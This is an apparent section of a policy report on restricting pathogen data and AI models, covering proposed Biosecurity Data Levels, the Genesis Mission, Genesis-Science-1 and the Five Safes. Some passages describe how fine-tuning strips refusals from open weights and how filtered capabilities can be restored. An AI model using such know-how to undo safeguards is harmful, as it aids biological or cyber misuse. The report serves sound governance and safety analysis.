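An AI model trained on data about pathogens, the viruses and other organisms that cause disease, might learn to predict or design more harmful viruses, which could help someone make a biological weapon. These data can therefore be dangerous to release even when, unlike health records and human genomes, they reveal nothing about particular people. In February 2026, researchers at American and British universities and research institutes proposed sorting new pathogen data into five levels and restricting access to the riskiest.

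### Why privacy protections don't help

Removing names doesn't make dual-use data safer. Differential privacy wouldn't help either, because it hides individual records but not general patterns, which are the hazard in pathogen data.

Consent is also less useful. A patient can decide whether to accept the risk of sharing a record, but nobody can accept the risk of a pandemic on behalf of everyone else. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Bioinfohazards*, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the proposal's lead authors, says that medicine has strong rules to protect the individual patient but weaker ones for risks to society as a whole.

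*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) points out that someone who misused a model to design a pathogen would still face significant barriers to building and testing it. But *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are putting capabilities that once belonged to state programmes within reach of more people.

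Pannu worries most about small groups and lone attackers. A government has little reason to want a pandemic weapon, because it would struggle to protect its own population from one. If that is right, access controls could be worthwhile even if they would not stop a foreign intelligence service.

### The five levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argues for restrictions. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), gives the details. More than 100 researchers endorsed an earlier statement, written after a conference on biotechnology, that called for data controls in general. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* incorrectly reports that they endorsed the framework in these papers.

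The proposal calls its tiers Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could reasonably be expected to learn from it. The names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access control | Examples of safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None | Optional monitoring |
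| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, limits on download speed |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Hardware security keys, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion or resistance to treatment, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use | Secure research environment, decoy records |
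| BDL-4 | Enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, in viruses likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | Secure research environment, facial recognition |

Each level would include the safeguards of the levels below it, so a BDL-3 dataset would also have their logs and security keys. A watermark is a hidden mark that lets officials trace a leaked copy. A decoy is a fake record that no legitimate project should need, so opening it raises an alarm.

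Some of these tools are immature. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks may not survive editing, and that software for spotting suspicious behaviour lacks good data on normal use. If a platform had 5,000 users, one of whom meant harm, and the software flagged 1% of the honest ones, staff would have to investigate about 50 innocent people and might still miss the dangerous user.

Security keys would make it harder to borrow someone else's account, as happened at UK Biobank. But a researcher could still lend a colleague both the key and the password, which is presumably why the upper levels add checks on the user's face and typing.

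At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would run their code on the platform that holds the data. Checkers would have to screen whatever users export for dangerous biological content as well as individual records. The weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data would have to stay on the platform. Training a large model there would also take more computing power than most such platforms have.

Most biological data would stay at BDL-0. The *Science* paper calls for preserving open access "in almost all domains", and Cognitive Revolution puts the share of data under new restrictions at about 1%. That estimate refers to data connecting a virus's genetic sequence to dangerous properties. BDL-1 also covers ordinary sequences from many viruses, so the share under at least light control could be higher.

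### Who would classify the data

The controls would apply only to newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. A project would then go through three steps:

1. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist chooses a level, ideally with a simple tool from the Board.
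2. A committee at the institution or in the region reviews the choice by a guaranteed deadline. The Board itself reviews the most worrying kinds of experiment.
3. A scientist who disagrees with the decision can appeal to an independent body.

The deadline and the right of appeal are meant to address complaints about NIH. Its committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. The proposal also keeps the Board separate from NIH, because an agency may not objectively judge the dangers of research it pays for.

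The rules would apply to private companies. Current US policy on dual-use research covers only institutions that take government money, although a lot of pathogen research happens elsewhere. If Congress is slow to act, NIH could write a first version under the proposal for the scientists it funds. That would be quicker but would not cover companies.

### Does withholding data limit what a model can do?

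The proposal assumes that a model can't easily gain a capability without the relevant data, and there is a good general reason to believe this. A computer can master chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, but the National Academies note that most of the rules of biology are unknown, so models have to find patterns in large collections of measurements. AlphaFold, for example, needed the Protein Data Bank. *From capability uplift to capability governance* reports that the National Academies treat the availability of data as a leading indicator of what AI will be able to do.

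Some developers have tested the premise by leaving data out. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded viral proteins from its training data, and it did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, including people, and the model made poor predictions about human viruses.

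The most systematic test comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied a family of protein models ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Excluding viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses, especially those that infect humans, but largely preserved their performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. However, later training on viral proteins can restore the lost performance.

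Excluding data from training therefore gives only temporary protection if the data remain public. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited such exclusions as a reason they could safely publish a model's weights. That reasoning is weak if anyone can download the excluded data, and much stronger if access to the data is controlled. The experiments thus support restricting data at the source more than they support relying on each developer's restraint.

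The tests measured how well models predict properties of viruses and proteins. Making a weapon takes much more than that, so the results don't show that the restrictions would prevent an attack.

It's also uncertain which data matter most. Bloomfield and colleagues put the strictest controls on functional data, which record both a virus's genetic sequence and what the virus does. They concede that some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone. If larger models can do this for the most dangerous traits, the upper levels would protect less than intended, and they say the framework would need revision.

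### Can anyone draw the line?

"Risky data are hard to define," according to the National Academies. Scientists usually can't tell which features of the training data led a neural network to a particular prediction. So they can't know in advance which few records to remove to stop a model from predicting that a virus is more harmful while still letting it predict that a virus is safe to use in a vaccine. They would have to exclude large amounts of data instead, which the National Academies consider impractical and more likely to hinder research.

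This is a serious objection to deleting data from training sets, but a weaker one to controlling access. Under the proposed levels, an approved vaccine researcher could still train a model on restricted data, so nobody has to separate the useful records from the harmful ones. Researchers would have to spend time on applications and accept the inconvenience of working in a secure research environment, and these burdens grow quickly if the categories are broad.

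The proposed levels are still vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American research rules for requiring scientists to judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", yet they use the same words to define their own levels. They say the Board would turn the levels into objective rules that name particular virus families, types of data and quantities. Until those rules are written, it's hard to know how many laboratories they would affect or how often two committees would disagree. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity expert who supports the idea, says it is still unclear whether controls on human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover more of biology.

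Another difficulty is the mosaic effect. Judd (2026) warns in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that someone could combine individually low-risk records to work out characteristics of a pathogen that no single collection reveals. A committee that classifies one dataset at a time could miss this risk. The proposal includes monitoring for unusual combinations of datasets, but this would help only with data that require a login.

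Pannu, quoted in Axios, argues for acting despite these doubts because people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, and the worst outcomes are worth trying to prevent. Pannu doesn't claim to know that a catastrophe will happen. Pannu also points out that developers already exclude virus data without expert guidance on what to leave out. Even imperfect levels might be better than each company's guess.

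### Would the rules have slowed the response to Covid-19?

Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia applied the proposal to the early pandemic in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it enters human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates. The World Health Organization did not declare a pandemic until March. Turner thinks much of this early research would have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

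Under the proposal, governments would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Turner objects that this exception would be hardest to use when it was most needed. In January 2020, an expert panel would have had to decide whether a little-known virus justified lifting them, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread and perhaps before the panel had met.

The controls might have done less damage than this suggests. The genome on its own would probably have been BDL-1, and approved researchers could have used the more sensitive results from the start. Pannu told Cognitive Revolution that designing the vaccine on a computer was quick, while clinical trials, regulation and distribution took much longer. But a delay at the beginning can hold up every later step, and scientists who had never worked on such viruses would have had to apply for access during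 an emergency.

The exception also leaves out relatives of the pathogen causing an outbreak. Pannu explains that vaccine designers knew what to target because of years of research on an earlier, related coronavirus. That older virus was not causing an outbreak in 2020, so the exception would not have opened data about it.

Turner wants an exception that works quickly and doesn't depend on a committee's deliberations. Restrictions could lift automatically when health authorities report a cluster of serious cases from a new pathogen, and the panel could restore them later. Waiting for an official pandemic declaration would have lifted restrictions about two months too late in 2020. But an automatic rule would sometimes release data about a virus that turned out to be a false alarm, and nobody could recall the copies.

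### Public copies and researchers in poorer countries

US law strictly controls who may possess certain dangerous pathogens, but Judd notes that it does not control access to their genetic sequences, many of which anyone can already download from government databases. So critics can fairly ask what a new restriction on pathogen data would achieve.

Yassif agrees that trying to remove public data would probably be futile, and adds that it could harm public health systems that rely on the data. But most of the data needed to train future biological models does not exist yet. Controls on new data could still reduce risk, as long as models can learn something from it that they can't learn from existing data. That seems likely for data from large experiments designed for AI training, but less likely for one more sequence of a familiar virus, which would add little risk and might not be worth restricting.

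A restriction in one country also achieves little if a laboratory elsewhere publishes the same results. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. Pannu is hopeful because China and the United States would both suffer in a pandemic. But that shared interest does not guarantee agreement, and a country that keeps its data open might attract research from countries that restrict theirs.

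Controls could also shut out scientists in poorer countries, who may be the closest to an outbreak. Checks on whether a user is legitimate tend to favour people at rich, well-known institutions. A legitimate researcher at a new institute with no website and few publications could fail them. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, says that giving responsible users in every part of the world access to its own AI system is a key challenge. It discussed the problem at a workshop held with the World Health Organization's African office in Nairobi in March 2026.

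Pannu replies that legitimate researchers should have access, and that the aim is to end anonymous downloads. The proposal also asks Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories would not have to build their own secure systems. This would help American laboratories, but it leaves open who would pay for users abroad. CEPI's use of clear, objective criteria set in advance is a useful addition because it gives a rejected applicant something specific to challenge. The proposal's right to appeal covers rejections too, but a scientist in Nairobi would need a practical way to use it.

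Secrecy has another drawback. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that when outsiders can't access a dataset, they can't easily judge what a model trained on it might be able to do. The users approved for controlled access should therefore include independent safety testers.

### Controlling the models as well

Restricting data does little good if someone trains a model on it and publishes the weights. In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposed a parallel system for models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts biological models into four levels of risk and distinguishes between giving users the full model and letting them only query it through a hosted service.

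| Risk of misuse | Who can have the full model | Who can use the hosted service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4. High | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

A model's level depends mainly on how much it could help someone cause harm. Carter and Butchello would consider a higher level if the developers used new experimental data, if the model can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism. A tool that predicts whether two proteins interact would be at level 1, and a model trained on high-risk pathogens and tested against new laboratory results would be at level 4.

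The checks on users would become stricter as the risk increases. Someone who wants a full level 2 model would need a working email address and a link to a relevant institution. For level 3, staff might also hold a video call or look at the person's publications, and for level 4 they would ask for evidence of the project, such as a grant.

The hosted service has looser checks because staff can block dangerous requests, whereas someone with the full model can remove its built-in safeguards. It can also help poorer laboratories because it supplies the computing power and requires less technical skill, though its users can't inspect the model.

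Carter and Butchello based the framework on case studies, expert interviews and a workshop, which makes it a reasonable starting point. But nobody has yet measured how many dangerous users such checks would stop or how many honest users would give up. The framework would also be a big change, because developers typically publish the weights of specialised biological models today. Even general models trained on a wide range of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory testing, would be at level 2 and no longer open for anyone to download.

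In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Turner, who sits on promotion committees, doubts that many academics would go along with the proposal. Turner writes that universities have only recently learned to reward scientists for sharing open software, and most would give no credit for a carefully restricted release. Running a hosted service also costs money for years after a grant ends. Carter and Butchello propose that funders provide free or cheap computing to developers who follow the rules, which would solve the cost problem but would not lead universities to give credit for restricted releases.

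The two proposals work better together than separately. If a model's code and training data are public, a skilled person with enough computing power can build an equivalent model, however carefully the developer guards the original. Controlling the data prevents this. Controlling the weights is also necessary because a published model can reveal what it learned from restricted data. Data controls could also let developers publish more models, because releasing a model that lacks a dangerous capability is safer if strangers can't get the data needed to add it.

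### What governments have adopted

The US government, at least, has been slow to adopt the proposal. In 2025 a commission set up by Congress recommended a Web of Biological Data, a single point of access to biological data from federally funded research. Judd, who argues that it should have graded levels of access, reported in May 2026 that no legislation had created it. By then, federal agencies were already gathering biological data for AI under the Genesis Mission. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes American governance of AI and biology as "fragmented and slow", with mostly voluntary safeguards on the leading models.

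Organisations outside government have begun to try the idea. CEPI is designing managed access to data and tools for its vaccine development system. NTI planned to define its risk levels more precisely and build a platform to show how its framework could work.

The delay matters more for rules on data than for most other regulation, because the proposed levels cover only new data. They will not cover anything that laboratories publish openly before the rules take effect.

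## The Genesis Mission: federal research data and an open-weight model

The Genesis Mission is an American programme to speed up research by training AI on federal scientific data. The Department of Energy (DOE), which has 17 national laboratories, leads it. The White House wants the programme to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Approved teams use data and commercial AI models on a shared platform. DOE also plans to publish the weights of a science model, Genesis-Science-1, for anyone to download. The department has said a good deal about controlling access to the platform but very little about how it will decide whether a model is safe to publish.

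### What the executive order requires

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Department of Energy (DOE) to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines supercomputers, AI models, datasets and automated laboratories. The data can include open scientific datasets, collections curated by federal agencies, companies' own data, and synthetic data from DOE's computers. The order names no datasets, but the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* mentions energy, health and manufacturing. The mission could therefore involve data about people as well as data from physics experiments.

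DOE had until 24 March 2026 to choose its first datasets and models and to plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and approved companies. It had until 21 August to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem.

The platform has to follow existing rules on classified information and cybersecurity. Outside partners must comply with privacy law and export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, and DOE must apply "the highest standards of vetting" to users. The order also requires DOE to write standard agreements for sharing data and models, and to settle who owns discoveries, including those from AI-directed experiments. Partnerships should "maximize public benefit", but companies don't have to publish anything in return for access.

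Most of these provisions require DOE to apply existing laws. They include no test for when a combination of permitted datasets becomes dangerous, and no rule for publishing a trained model. DOE must report to the president every year on the platform, its users and its partnerships, with the first report due by 24 November 2026. The order doesn't require DOE to publish the report or to address leaks, misuse or release decisions in it.

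A later president could also revoke the order. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who runs the mission, wants Congress to write it into law, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

### A shared platform, with data held by each laboratory

*AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (Grisham, 2026), a set of slides by one of the mission's data leads, describes a federated design, in which DOE doesn't move all its data to one place. Each laboratory or programme continues to curate its own data and control who can use it, under a contract that sets the requirements for joining the platform. Users find the data through shared catalogues and reach it through a common gateway. A catalogue entry may be only a short record that software can search, but the most important published datasets should also have a longer datasheet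 on how scientists made them and what their limits are.

The platform is supposed to work in open, restricted and classified environments, according to the Department of Energy's *infrastructure team fact sheet*. Grisham's slides show green, yellow and red security zones, which are effectively access tiers and presumably correspond to these environments.

Leaving data with the people who know it best is sensible, and it means that one careless laboratory can't expose everything. But two laboratories might make different decisions about similar data, and neither may see what a user could learn by combining them. Grisham lists the mosaic effect among the challenges that DOE still has to solve. With 1,000 datasets on the platform, there would be

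1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

possible pairs, far too many for staff to review one by one. An AI agent working for an approved user could search through a lot of them.

Grisham suggests storing the agents' reasoning and results so that the platform can reuse them, which would make access control harder. If an agent reads a restricted dataset and writes a summary, the summary needs the same restrictions as the data, or a user without permission could learn from it what the data contains. Grisham also names the difference between human and agent access as an unsolved problem.

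These problems matter most for data such as old nuclear research. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a set of Department of Energy slides from March 2026, describes a project that would digitise eight decades of this research into a secure, searchable database. Some of the reports may be harmless separately but useful to a weapons programme when searched together. The slides show access controls and secure enclaves (isolated areas for sensitive work), but they also show that an expert group was still devising the plan for vetting users. The department doesn't appear to have published a finished plan.

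DOE first showed the platform in public on 22 July 2026, about a month before the deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that users can sign in with their institution's account, choose from several AI models through a "Model Access Gateway", and start work without waiting for a purchase order. The demonstration was a recorded video, so it is weak evidence of how well the platform worked.

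### Who can use it, and on what terms

The clearest way to get access is to win a Genesis research award. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), the first 278 winning teams came from 342 institutions, and DOE had 297 projects by October. DOE had received more than 5,000 proposals, so about one in 18 won one of the first awards. It's unclear whether a researcher without an award can apply just to use the data.

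The mission's technical director, Brian Spears, says the platform "levels the playing field" between institutions. That is a fair description for those whose proposals DOE selected. Unlike the Landsat and weather archives, the platform offers computing power as well as data. But it doesn't help a university whose proposal DOE rejected, unless there is another way to get access.

Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. The total is about eight times the $293 million DOE set aside for the research awards, though the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. Companies were also the largest group of participants in the first awards,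 partly because large teams had to include a company.

The terms of these agreements don't seem to be public. The most important ones here are whether a company may train its own models on laboratory data or scientists' questions, and whether it must delete what it receives. If companies can keep this material, they could gain an advantage like the one Chinese contractors got from police video. Involving several competing companies reduces that risk, but a small firm outside the programme would still be at a disadvantage.

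Some work can avoid the problem because the platform's design includes models that run on the laboratories' own computers. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the company Reflection AI will supply open-weight models to the national laboratories. A laboratory that runs such a model itself doesn't have to send its data to anyone.

The programme has grown quickly. In July 2026 the government announced more than $5 billion for it from over 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Some of that money may come at the expense of other research, although Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

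### What will go into Genesis-Science-1

DOE and Arcee AI, a San Francisco company, announced Genesis-Science-1 on 22 July 2026. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a language model with about a trillion parameters that should be able to repair old research software, run simulations and recover when the simulations fail. Arcee's largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters. The company is small by industry standards, and *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports its statement that all its 2025 models together cost about $20 million.

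The laboratories may contribute experimental data, simulation results, computer logs, collections on materials and chemistry, and research software. Arcee will choose the training data from what it receives, train the model and release it, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). DOE must clear its material for release before it enters the programme, presumably by checking for classified and export-controlled information.

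That review is an important protection, because a model that memorises some of its training data reveals little if every item was already fit to publish. But reviewing items individually could miss what the model learns from all of them together.

Universities, companies and non-profits can also offer data. Department of Energy (2026) lists five checks on their applications: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. None explicitly covers dual-use data, though "rights and handling" might. The first contributors of basic training data had to apply by 14 August and deliver by 28 August, which left two weeks for any review.

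Contributors keep ownership of their material and decide how others may use it. If, for example, a company lets Arcee train on its laboratory logs but forbids publication of the logs, the published model might still reproduce parts that it had memorised.

| Part of Genesis-Science-1 | What DOE and Arcee have said |
| --- | --- |
| Model weights | They will publish them |
| Technical report | They will publish it |
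| Sample research tasks and demonstrations | They will publish some |
| Full training data | No promise to publish |
| Software that controls the model's actions | Not listed in the planned release |

Arcee planned to release the model by the end of 2026. A Department of Energy web page from late October lists the open models as announced but doesn't link to a release, and no release seems to have been reported by early December.

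### The safety evaluation so far promised

The announcements describe scientific tests in some detail. The model must carry a research project from plan to report, change its approach when the evidence changes, and leave a record that another researcher can check. DOE's scientists will judge whether the results are sound.

The announcements also describe controls on what the model can do. It will use approved tools in isolated environments, people will approve decisions that affect safety or security, and it won't have blanket access to Department of Energy systems. These are good rules for a laboratory, but they depend on software around the model, and someone who downloads the weights can run the model without that software. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* acknowledges that open weights don't remove the need for such controls, and that each institution must enforce its own.

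Neither the Department of Energy (DOE) nor Arcee has announced tests of whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. DOE's *models team fact sheet* says the mission's benchmarks will cover safety but doesn't specify what kind. DOE may well be planning misuse tests, since its laboratories employ some of the country's leading experts on nuclear weapons. If so, it should say what the tests will measure and which results would stop the release.

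A voluntary federal process could also help. In June 2026 an executive order encouraged developers of advanced AI to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to new models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). DOE hasn't said whether Genesis-Science-1 will go through this process.

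### Why a government might publish weights

A laboratory with its own copy of a model can run it on sensitive data without sending the data to a company. It can also retrain the model for a narrow field and keep one version for years. Keeping the same version helps with reproducibility, because nobody can repeat an experiment that relied on a company's hosted model if the company changes or withdraws it.

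Reflection AI goes further and argues that "you can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." This is an exaggeration, and the Genesis platform itself offers scientists closed commercial models. Closed models are harder to inspect, but scientists can still check the results.

The other main argument is about supply. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, told Fortune that the United States "kind of dropped the ball on open source". Arcee says that institutions doing sensitive work need to know who trained a model and which country's laws apply to its maker. That is reasonable, but American models can have security flaws too, so buyers would still need to test them.

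Much of this case doesn't depend on open release. DOE could give the weights to its laboratories and approved universities without publishing them.

| Purpose | Would controlled access to the weights be enough? |
| --- | --- |
| Run the model on a laboratory's own computers | Yes |
| Keep one version for years | Yes |
| Retrain it for a specialised field | Yes |
| Let others repeat published results | Yes, if they can get approval |
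| Let anyone inspect the model | No |
| Give American companies a free model to build on | Only those that DOE approves |

The case for open release therefore depends mainly on the people who would miss out under controlled access, such as small companies, independent safety researchers and scientists in other countries. The Department of Energy (2026) gives this kind of reason, saying it wants to lower barriers to advanced AI "for the public good". The history of Landsat suggests the benefit could be large, because the users who gained most were often people nobody had planned for.

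### How much risk would publication add?

DOE can't recall published weights or see how people use them, and users can remove the safeguards. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further on examples of such requests paired with helpful answers until it stops refusing.

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the US Department of Commerce, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them. Models have improved a lot since, so its conclusion is now mostly of historical interest.

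A better way to measure the risk is to assume that attackers will remove the safeguards, as OpenAI did in a later test. Before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and it added only slightly to the biological abilities of open models that people could already download. However, OpenAI was testing its own product.

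Even if DOE left dangerous material out of the training data, users could restore the missing ability with later training, as happened in AISI's experiments with protein models. DOE would therefore have to consider the abilities users could add to Genesis-Science-1 as well as those it has on release.

Existing open models reduce the added risk of releasing Genesis-Science-1. An autumn 2026 report by Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, put them two to five months behind the best closed ones, according to AIAIAI.FYI's AI news page *Open source*. McQuade says Arcee is trying to catch up with one of the Chinese models. If Genesis-Science-1 only matches models that anyone can already download, withholding it would do little to stop a criminal who wants general help with chemistry or code.

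The main reason to build Genesis-Science-1 is to train a model on the national laboratories' data. Most of the added risk would also come from that data, because no other open model has been trained on it. Logs from failed simulations could be very useful to researchers who want to avoid the same mistakes, and in a few fields just as useful to a weapons programme. The planned first subjects, which include materials science, energy systems and old research software, seem less worrying than virology. But a model that can write code and use tools for hours might also help with hacking, whatever its intended subject.

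Comparing each model only with the latest public ones can miss risk that accumulates over several releases. If each release makes some harmful task 10% easier than the previous one did, every step looks minor, but after five releases the task is 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.6 times as easy. DOE should therefore also compare its models with a fixed starting point, such as the open models available when the mission began.

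On the current evidence, publishing a model trained on reviewed data about materials and energy could well be justified, but DOE hasn't yet shown that it is. It could first offer the model to approved teams on the Genesis platform, let independent experts try to misuse it, and publish the weights a few months later if they find nothing serious. This would slow outside researchers somewhat, but the delay is worth accepting because publishing the weights can't be undone. DOE already has most of the platform it would need.

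### What DOE has not disclosed about release decisions

Arcee's announcement gives the company responsibility for "evaluation and release", while DOE's release review covers the material that goes into the model. Neither makes clear whether DOE must approve the finished weights or could stop Arcee from publishing them. Arcee has a commercial interest in releasing on time, so it shouldn't decide alone whether to release the model.

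DOE also doesn't appear to have published its agreement with Arcee, a list of the datasets it has approved, or the licence for the weights. It hasn't said whether outside experts will test the model, or whether it would publish their results. It asks that open models in the programme have "transparent provenance", meaning a clear record of where they came from. A list of training datasets would be a good start, and DOE could describe sensitive ones in general terms.

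Future models will raise the same questions, because DOE expects to invite new contributions every three months and has named biology among the fields it wants open models to serve. These decisions will be harder than those about the government weather models, because a general science model has many uses and the next version may be trained on quite different data.

### Bio Genesis: from energy data to human biology

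NIH runs Bio Genesis, the medical part of the mission. It aims, within ten years, to halve the time a discovery takes to reach patients, according to NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission*. In October 2026, NIH (2026) announced that it would work with DOE and the non-profit Biohub on data for "Super Intelligence" models. Federal agencies now use that term instead of AI under an executive order, according to a notice from NIH (2026).

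The partners want to build a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a disease or a drug. Researchers could then try thousands of treatments on a computer and test only the most promising in the laboratory. NIH will bring together existing biomedical datasets and help Biohub put suitable ones into a standard format. The partners also need new measurements, because scientists have tested only a small share of the possible combinations of cells and treatments.

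Much of this data, such as measurements from laboratory cells that scientists have used for decades, may be safe to publish. But NIH's 2025 rule would bar publication of any generative model trained on its controlled-access genomes, and NIH's draft policy would cover detailed RNA data, which scientists commonly use to measure how cells respond. If the government adopts the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, they could also cover data on how human cells respond to dangerous viruses.

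The October announcement doesn't specify which datasets NIH will use, who will have access to the combined collection, or whether anyone will publish the finished models. NIH should settle these questions before training begins. If developers train a model on both controlled genomes and open cell data, the current rule would prevent them from publishing it, even if most of what it learned came from the open data. They could publish a separate model trained only on the open data, though it might predict less well for genetic differences that appear only in the controlled data.

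## Matching access to risk: what the nine cases imply for data and models

The evidence of harm varies a lot between the nine cases. In this table, "predicted" means people have argued a harm could happen, "demonstrated" means researchers have shown it could, and "documented" means it has happened outside a test.

| Data or model | Access | Who gained most | What failed, or what people feared | Evidence of harm |
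| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landsat images (and Karnataka's land records) | Open release (land records open to search) | New users of the images; wealthier users of the land records | Little for Landsat; loss of land in Karnataka | Landsat: none. Karnataka: documented in interviews |
| Protein structures and ERA5 weather records | Open release | AI companies, and people who use their models | Companies keep some newer models to themselves | Restrictions documented; net public loss not shown |
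| Chinese police video | Selective private access | Police contractors | Suppression of protest; a closed market | Statistical evidence on protest; market harm predicted |
| Australian Medicare bills | Open release | Few people, as the file was soon withdrawn | Linkage attacks on patients | Demonstrated; no injury documented |
| 2010 US census tables | Open release | Users of local statistics | Reconstruction of individual records | Demonstrated; no injury documented |
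| UK Biobank records | Controlled access | Approved health researchers | Accidental uploads and sale listings | Leaks documented; no injury documented |
| Foresight, and models trained on NIH genomes | Secure research environment; approved users | Researchers, with little proven benefit to patients yet | Memorisation; use beyond the agreed purpose | Leaks predicted; dispute over purpose documented |
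| Pathogen data | Mostly open; five levels proposed | Vaccine and disease researchers | Help with biological weapons | Predicted |
| Genesis Mission | Approved teams; open weights planned | Award winners and partner companies | Mosaic effect; misuse of published weights | Predicted |

The clearest harms were in Karnataka, where poorer people lost land, and in China, where police use of AI appears to have reduced protest. Nobody had to re-identify anyone in either place, because the land records named landholders and the cameras filmed faces. Medicare, the census and UK Biobank had serious privacy weaknesses, but nobody is known to have been harmed by them. An agency that checks only whether someone could recover names would therefore miss the best-documented harms, so it also has to consider who will use the data and for what.

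### The Five Safes

The Five Safes is a framework that covers these wider questions. Britain's Office for National Statistics devised it in 2003 while planning a facility where academics could analyse confidential records, according to Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*. It splits a decision about access into five parts:

- Safe projects: is this a lawful and ethical use of the data?
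- Safe people: do the users have the skills to handle the data, and will they follow the rules?
- Safe settings: does the place where they work prevent misuse?
- Safe data: do the records contain more detail than the project needs?
- Safe outputs: could the results expose someone?

The name is a little misleading, because an arrangement doesn't have to be strong on all five. Green and Ritchie describe three versions of one dataset. If an agency posts the data online, it can't control who uses it or how, so it has to anonymise the data fully. If people download the data under a licence, the agency has some control over who they are, but users make mistakes, so it should still remove a lot of detail. If the agency keeps the data in a secure facility that reviews projects, trains users and checks every output, it may need to remove little more than names.

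Official statistics bodies use the Five Safes framework to design their systems and explain them to the public. A 2017 British law set up separate accreditation for projects, people, settings and outputs, and the level of detail in the data depends on those four. In 2022, Australia turned the Five Safes into five legal principles for sharing federal data. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Building confidence in the handling and use of data* recommends the framework to British statistics producers.

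*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) rates how much control a statistics office keeps under different access arrangements. When registered users download a file, the office has little control over what they use it for, where they analyse it or what results they release. The Australian Bureau of Statistics therefore strictly limits the detail in such files. UK Biobank's old downloads had similarly weak controls but were as detailed as data held in a secure facility.

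The next table shows which of the five failed in each case where something went wrong. These classifications are inferences from the case histories, and some failures could fit under another heading.

| Case | What went wrong | Which "safe" failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare bills and Victorian travel records | Researchers identified people in public files | Data |
| 2010 census | The Census Bureau rebuilt records from its own tables | Outputs |
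| UK Biobank uploads | Researchers published records along with their code | People, settings |
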